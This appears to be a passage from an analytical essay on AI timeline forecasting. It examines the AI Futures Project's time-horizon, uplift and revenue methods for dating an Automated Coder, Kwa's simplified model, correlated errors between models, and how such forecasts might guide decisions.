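titotal endorses none of these and doesn't consider them equally likely. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the top two rows. The comparison also breaks the rule about using the same data, because two of the curves fit only if the modeller ignores the early AIs. That is partly the point, since a plausible excuse for dropping a few data points can move the date by years.

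Even these six curves don't cover every possibility. Most of them assume that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is achievable soon, and that METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. If AI can reach very long horizons and still lack something a good researcher needs, all six curves are too early.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its own structural comparison. It now sets the effective compute required for an Automated Coder in three ways, based on time horizon (as before), coding uplift, and revenue.

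The time horizon method extrapolates the horizon as effective compute grows, until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. Its weakness is that people disagree about how much horizon growth accelerates, which can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone. Because the curve depends on capability rather than the date, the forecast can change if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research.

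Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of a company's chips that serve customers. The forecasters allow for this by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold a year. If the milestone corresponded to 30 times today's revenue, it would arrive in about 18 months at the historical rate and 25 months at a fivefold rate.

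The uplift method works differently, because the model already calculates uplift. One of its modules combines the work of human coders and AI agents at each level of capability. The forecasters have to pin down three things in it:

- today's uplift
- how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread out, for example whether there is a long tail of very hard ones
- the capability at which AIs alone can do the full range of tasks, which is the Automated Coder.

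The other two methods each calculate the last of these from their own trend. In the uplift method, the forecasters enter how fast uplift is rising today, and the module calculates the capability the Automated Coder needs. The uplift at that point is therefore an output of the model, and its median is 32. Kokotajlo enters 20 in the simple version because companies can also use AIs for coding tasks that humans would do more efficiently, and the full model leaves out this possibility.

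Unlike the simple model, the full model also lets the doubling time shrink. Its curve for the share of tasks automated levels off above 100%, so uplift accelerates as AI automates the last tasks. The two models are nearly the same far from the milestone.

### The evidence behind the uplift numbers

The simple uplift model is only as reliable as its three inputs, and one of them, today's uplift, is hard to measure. The table shows how much the model's result changes under different estimates of it that Lifland and colleagues discuss, with Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged.

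| Source for today's coding uplift | Uplift | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| METR study, low end | 1.04 | 44 |
| METR study, high end | 1.2 | 33 |
| Greenblatt's private estimate, for all AI research labour | 1.7 | 24 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees probably give estimates that are too high. The forecasters therefore have reason to choose a value in between, but the two sources give dates about two and a half years apart at the extremes.

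The doubling time comes mainly from the same company's data. The estimated uplift in Anthropic's surveys was 1.25 with one model and 4 with another released seven months later, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The later model, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-run trend in capability, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

The forecasters argue that exaggeration by employees wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown. That is right if people exaggerate by a constant factor. But the two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate is longer than the surveys suggest because he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both had the impression that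 growth was slower.

### How much the agreement is worth

The three methods, based on uplift, time horizon and revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the forecasters. Each forecaster chose their own weights for combining the methods, and uplift got the most weight. They think the uplift an Automated Coder would have is clearer than its time horizon or revenue, and that the trend in uplift is closer to a plain exponential. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and more directly related to coding than revenue is.

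Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident, and a calculation with only his numbers shows why it struck him. But the methods that agree are three ways of setting one number in a single model. They share everything in the model after that number, including future growth in chips and staff, the rising difficulty of software research and the effect of automation.

Suppose the methods put the milestone 18, 20 and 23 months away at today's rate of progress. The table shows what happens if growth in effective compute changes after the first year.

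| Growth after 12 months | Time horizon | Uplift | Revenue | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 months | 20 months | 23 months | 5 months |
| Half as fast | 24 months | 28 months | 34 months | 10 months |
| Twice as fast | 15 months | 16 months | 17.5 months | 2.5 months |

Because the dates move together, their agreement doesn't test the assumption that moved them. Faster growth also brings the dates closer together. Assuming that AI will speed up AI research therefore tends to make different methods agree, even if the assumption is wrong.

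The forecasters also chose the parameters for every method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, though Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters and calculated the dates afterwards. That rules out deliberate tuning, but someone who has thought about AI timelines for years can roughly predict which guesses give which dates. A stronger test would be to give each method to a different outside forecaster who couldn't see the others' work.

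Kokotajlo counts the grading of the AI 2027 scenario as a fourth method that roughly agrees with the others, since progress at 60% to 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder between mid-2027 and early 2028. But the grading's measures include revenue, time horizons and AI's speedup of software research, so much of its evidence is the same as the other methods use, and it compares that evidence with a scenario he helped write.

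The forecasters agreed with each other much less than their methods did. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjustments by judgement, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

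They use the same equations, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart and their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. In this comparison, the choice of method matters less than who sets the parameters. The changes in Kokotajlo's forecast suggest the same. In April, AI Futures Project reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, while time horizon was still the model's only method. In August, after the model had gained two new methods, his median moved by only about another half a year.

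Using several methods does help with errors that only one of them contains. Naam estimates that time horizons calculated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If a forecaster had not allowed for that gap, correcting a 33-fold error would delay the time horizon method's date by about 20 months, assuming a four-month doubling time. The correction would hardly affect the uplift method, which relies on how much faster engineers work.

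### Six more methods in November

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues used several new methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Filter the AI Futures Model for runs that match METR's estimate of AI's speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
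| Extend the growth in software speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend a graph of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are again fairly close together, within about a year and a half. The methods are more varied than the three in August, and some are deliberately cautious, leaving out any further speedup from automation. But the six estimates aren't independent, because the research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the forecasters used the filtered runs to judge which of its parameter settings were plausible. Both the filter and the graph of automated tasks depend on evidence from Anthropic. If progress there is unusually fast,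 or METR overestimated it, several of these dates are too early for the same reason.

Lifland's forecast changed most. By his new view, if the harder milestone is likely in 2027, his August median of January 2030 for the easier one was at least two years too late. This was not apparent from the three earlier methods, which agreed with each other.

The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028. That forecast also assumes that a superhuman researcher leads quickly to expertise outside AI research. Tadepalli says METR's evidence doesn't test this link. Adding more ways to estimate when a superhuman researcher will arrive wouldn't test it either.

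### What survives in Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's eight-parameter model is a more drastic comparison because it removes whole parts of the AI Futures Model, such as time horizon and research taste. In the METR note, he reports that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications".

This is good evidence that the parts he removed aren't needed to conclude that AI will do nearly all AI research by the mid-2030s if current growth continues. For example, someone who rejects the AI 2027 forecasters' arguments about infinite time horizons still needs a separate reason to reject Kwa's version.

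It is weaker evidence about dates, because the two models forecast different milestones. He also changed many things at once, and the changes don't all move the date in the same direction. Changing them one at a time would show how much of the similarity comes from effects that cancel out.

The parts he kept matter as much as the parts he changed. His note lists the differences between the two models, and most of what it doesn't list is common to both models.

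| Choice in both models | A rival version |
|---|---|
| Effective compute, a single number, determines what AI can do | Good algorithms and large training runs each limit capability separately |
| The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute | A long tail of tasks takes far more than the curve implies |
| Chips and staff are exogenous inputs | AI's earnings pay for more chips, as in GATE |
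| Data has no variable of its own | Data for some kinds of research grows slowly |

Kwa uses the S-curve because it is the simplest way to turn any number into a fraction, and because equal gains in capability should automate a constant share of the remaining work. The second reason is an intuition, and both models' forecasts would be too early if the last tasks were much harder to automate than it implies. On the single number, AI Futures Project now says the idea that training compute alone determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

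The two models also share some inputs. Kwa based his parameter ranges partly on other timelines models, and his projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. His claim about what any reasonable model would predict rests on experiments with his own model and variations on it. A rival from outside this family of models, such as a version of GATE with AI research added, would be a harder test.

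### What other fields do

Other fields have methods for comparing structures, and most would work for AI forecasts with some changes.

Health economists use structural sensitivity analysis. Their models estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost, and a typical structural choice is whether a drug's benefit continues after the patient stops taking it. The analyst reruns the model with the other assumption and reports both results. This takes little work and is easy to understand, but it tests only the alternatives somebody has thought of, and the reader gets a list of results without their probabilities. Some analysts instead turn the choice into a parameter with a probability for each option, like the delay term in the toy model at the start.

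Multiverse analysis, which comes from psychology, extends this to every reasonable combination of choices. The analyst lists the decisions that could have gone another way, including which data to drop, and runs every combination. Ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 versions. The results show whether a conclusion depends on a particular combination of choices. But the share of versions that support a conclusion isn't the probability that it's true, because the analyst decides what goes on the list, and ten small variations on one idea would outnumber a single version of a better one.

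Climate scientists compare models from dozens of research groups, all run with the same inputs, such as future emissions. They also run single models many times with different parameters, so they can distinguish how much results vary between structures from how much they vary within one. But the groups borrow code and ideas from each other, so thirty models provide fewer than thirty independent estimates, and nobody designed the collection to cover every plausible structure.

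AI forecasting has the same difficulty with far fewer models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, finds few independent models and modellers. The influential models typically come from single teams or individuals, and nobody has systematically reproduced the results or looked for coding errors. Individuals have done some of this for particular models, and the bugs they found suggest that more checking would be worthwhile. The review adds that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

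Yet the same review treats the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. Its own warning about correlated errors should weaken that inference. Survey respondents and prediction-market traders can read the models' forecasts, and they all react to the same new AI systems.

Bayesian model averaging gives each structure a weight:

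weight = prior probability of the structure × probability it gave to the observed data

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one, then mixes the forecasts in those proportions. If two structures start with equal weights and one gave the data three times the probability that the other did, they end up with weights of 75% and 25%. But two curves that fit the past equally well keep their starting weights, so the result mostly reflects the analyst's prior opinion. The average can also mislead. Mixing the AI 2027 curve's 37 months equally with the exponential's 73 gives an average of 55 months, a forecast that neither curve supports. Reporting both would be more informative.

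The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to allow for a model's own errors in 2001. In simplified form,

observation = model's result + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is a separate function that describes how far the model is from reality even at its best parameter values. Analysts estimate it together with the parameters, using the gaps between the model's output and the observations. This stops them from forcing a parameter to an absurd value to make a wrong equation fit. It works well when there are many observations, as with an engineering simulation that can be tested in a laboratory. However, a wrong parameter value and a discrepancy may explain the observations equally well. Outside the range of the data, the discrepancy is only as good as the analyst's prior guess about it, and forecasts of superhuman AI are very far outside that range.

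Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND helped develop, starts from the available choices instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan against thousands of possible futures, including futures from different models, to find the conditions in which it fails badly. They then look for a plan that does acceptably in most of those futures. They don't need to agree on one structure, but someone still has to choose the futures and the plans, and omitting a future can make a fragile plan look safe.

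### Why averaging can't remove a shared error

Averaging works when the models' errors differ, because forecasts that are too early offset those that are too late. It does not reduce an error that all the models share.

Suppose each model's date has a typical error of 24 months. If the errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of an average of n models is

24 × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

| Models averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
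|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 13.9 months | 21.5 months |
| 10 | 7.6 months | 20.5 months |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20.1 months |

Three models with a correlation of 0.7 between them provide about as much evidence as 1.25 independent models. Nobody has measured the correlation between the AI Futures Model's three methods, but it is probably high, given how much they share.

Disagreement between models doesn't reveal the error they share. If every candidate assumes that the number of chips will keep growing at the current rate, their predicted dates may differ by only a few months while all of them are years too early. Reweighting the candidates doesn't help, because no weighting can produce a result that they all exclude. The only remedies are to add a structure without the shared assumption or to state the assumption as a condition on the forecast.

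### Adjusting for errors nobody has found

The AI Futures forecasters differ in how much they adjust their results for unknown errors. Lifland moves his date later, but by less than he did with the AI 2027 model, because the new model has had more testing. Kokotajlo makes almost no adjustment, using a date one month earlier than the model's, with slightly more confidence.

With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

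It is possible to work out what he would have to believe for this to be exactly right. One answer is that there is a one in five chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in this case the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Other combinations would give the same totals, but writing one down lets people argue about whether one in five is too low for a model of this kind, given its predecessor's history.

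He gives reasons for both an earlier and a later date. He notes that the model's inputs were eight months old and that he had since come to expect more spending on AI, which would make the date earlier. But he also suspects that AI's judgement and alignment may improve more slowly than its technical ability and eventually hold back uplift. He expects unknown factors to make the date later overall.

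Moving the forecast date later has a mixed record. It seems to have helped with the AI 2027 model, but it probably made the August model's forecast worse, since the evidence in November pointed to faster progress than that model had allowed for. An unknown error could make a forecast either too early or too late, so widening the distribution at both ends would be safer unless there is a specific reason to expect delay.

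### Whether to base decisions on these models

titotal doesn't object to rough models as such. The objection is to people treating them as rigorous and making major life decisions because of them, which titotal had seen happen after AI 2027. In physics, titotal argues, a model needs strong conceptual support or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. titotal offers no rival forecast, and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

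The forecasters reply that everyone has to rely on some view of the future. Someone who goes to law school pays a lot early and benefits over decades, so going ahead as usual is a bet that AI won't upend the profession soon. Without a model, people have only their intuition, and the forecasters think intuition is better with a model than without one. They never asked people to trust the model completely. They also favour robust plans, as long as those plans hold up whether AI arrives soon or late.

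Whether a model improves on intuition depends partly on where its numbers came from. One commenter on the critique suspected that the forecasters had adjusted the technical details to match their intuitions. If so, the model is evidence of what some well-informed people believe, which is useful but much weaker than an independent calculation. Another commenter saw the model as a check that the forecasters' wider view didn't require an obvious break with existing trends. It can serve that purpose even if it can't establish a date.

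*The practical value of flawed models*, a mostly favorable reply to the critique, argues that doing nothing is also a bet. Many of the decisions people made after reading AI 2027, such as saving less for a few years or delaying children, seemed to the author like reasonable hedges. The author also doubts that robust plans always exist. In AI policy, someone who expects advanced AI within a few years should perhaps go into state government now, while someone who expects it in thirty should build expertise first. Splitting effort between the two could be a poor choice in either case.

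The next table gives these options made-up values to show what a forecast would have to establish.

| Plan | Advanced AI soon | Advanced AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Go into policy now | 10 | 3 |
| Build up expertise first | 2 | 9 |
| Divide the effort | 3 | 4 |

Going into policy now has the higher expected value if the chance of advanced AI soon is above 43%, and building expertise does if it is below. Dividing effort between the two is never best. Someone making this choice therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 43%, and structures that give different dates for advanced AI may still put the chance on the same side of that threshold.

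Suppose "soon" means an Automated Coder by January 2030. In August, all three AI Futures forecasters gave this at least a 50% chance, and Halstead's adjustment from 70% to 60% wouldn't change the decision. But they agree within one model, and only three of titotal's six curves reach Lifland's threshold by then. The decision therefore depends on which structures one takes seriously, and making the AI Futures Model more precise wouldn't settle it. For a choice with a critical probability of 5%, such as whether a government should have an emergency plan at all, even a modest weight on the faster curves would be enough.

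A single median is a poor guide to choices like these. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, warn that under exponential or faster growth, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may not be very informative for decisions. Lifland's August forecast, for example, has a median of January 2030 and an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

The RAND review recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. It also suggests agreeing in advance on signs that should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. This approach relies less on any one model structure, because the plan changes in response to events.

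But it works only if there is enough time to act after the sign appears, and the models also differ on how much time there will be. In the AI Futures Model's filtered runs, the median time from the speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 to a Superhuman AI Researcher is only three months.
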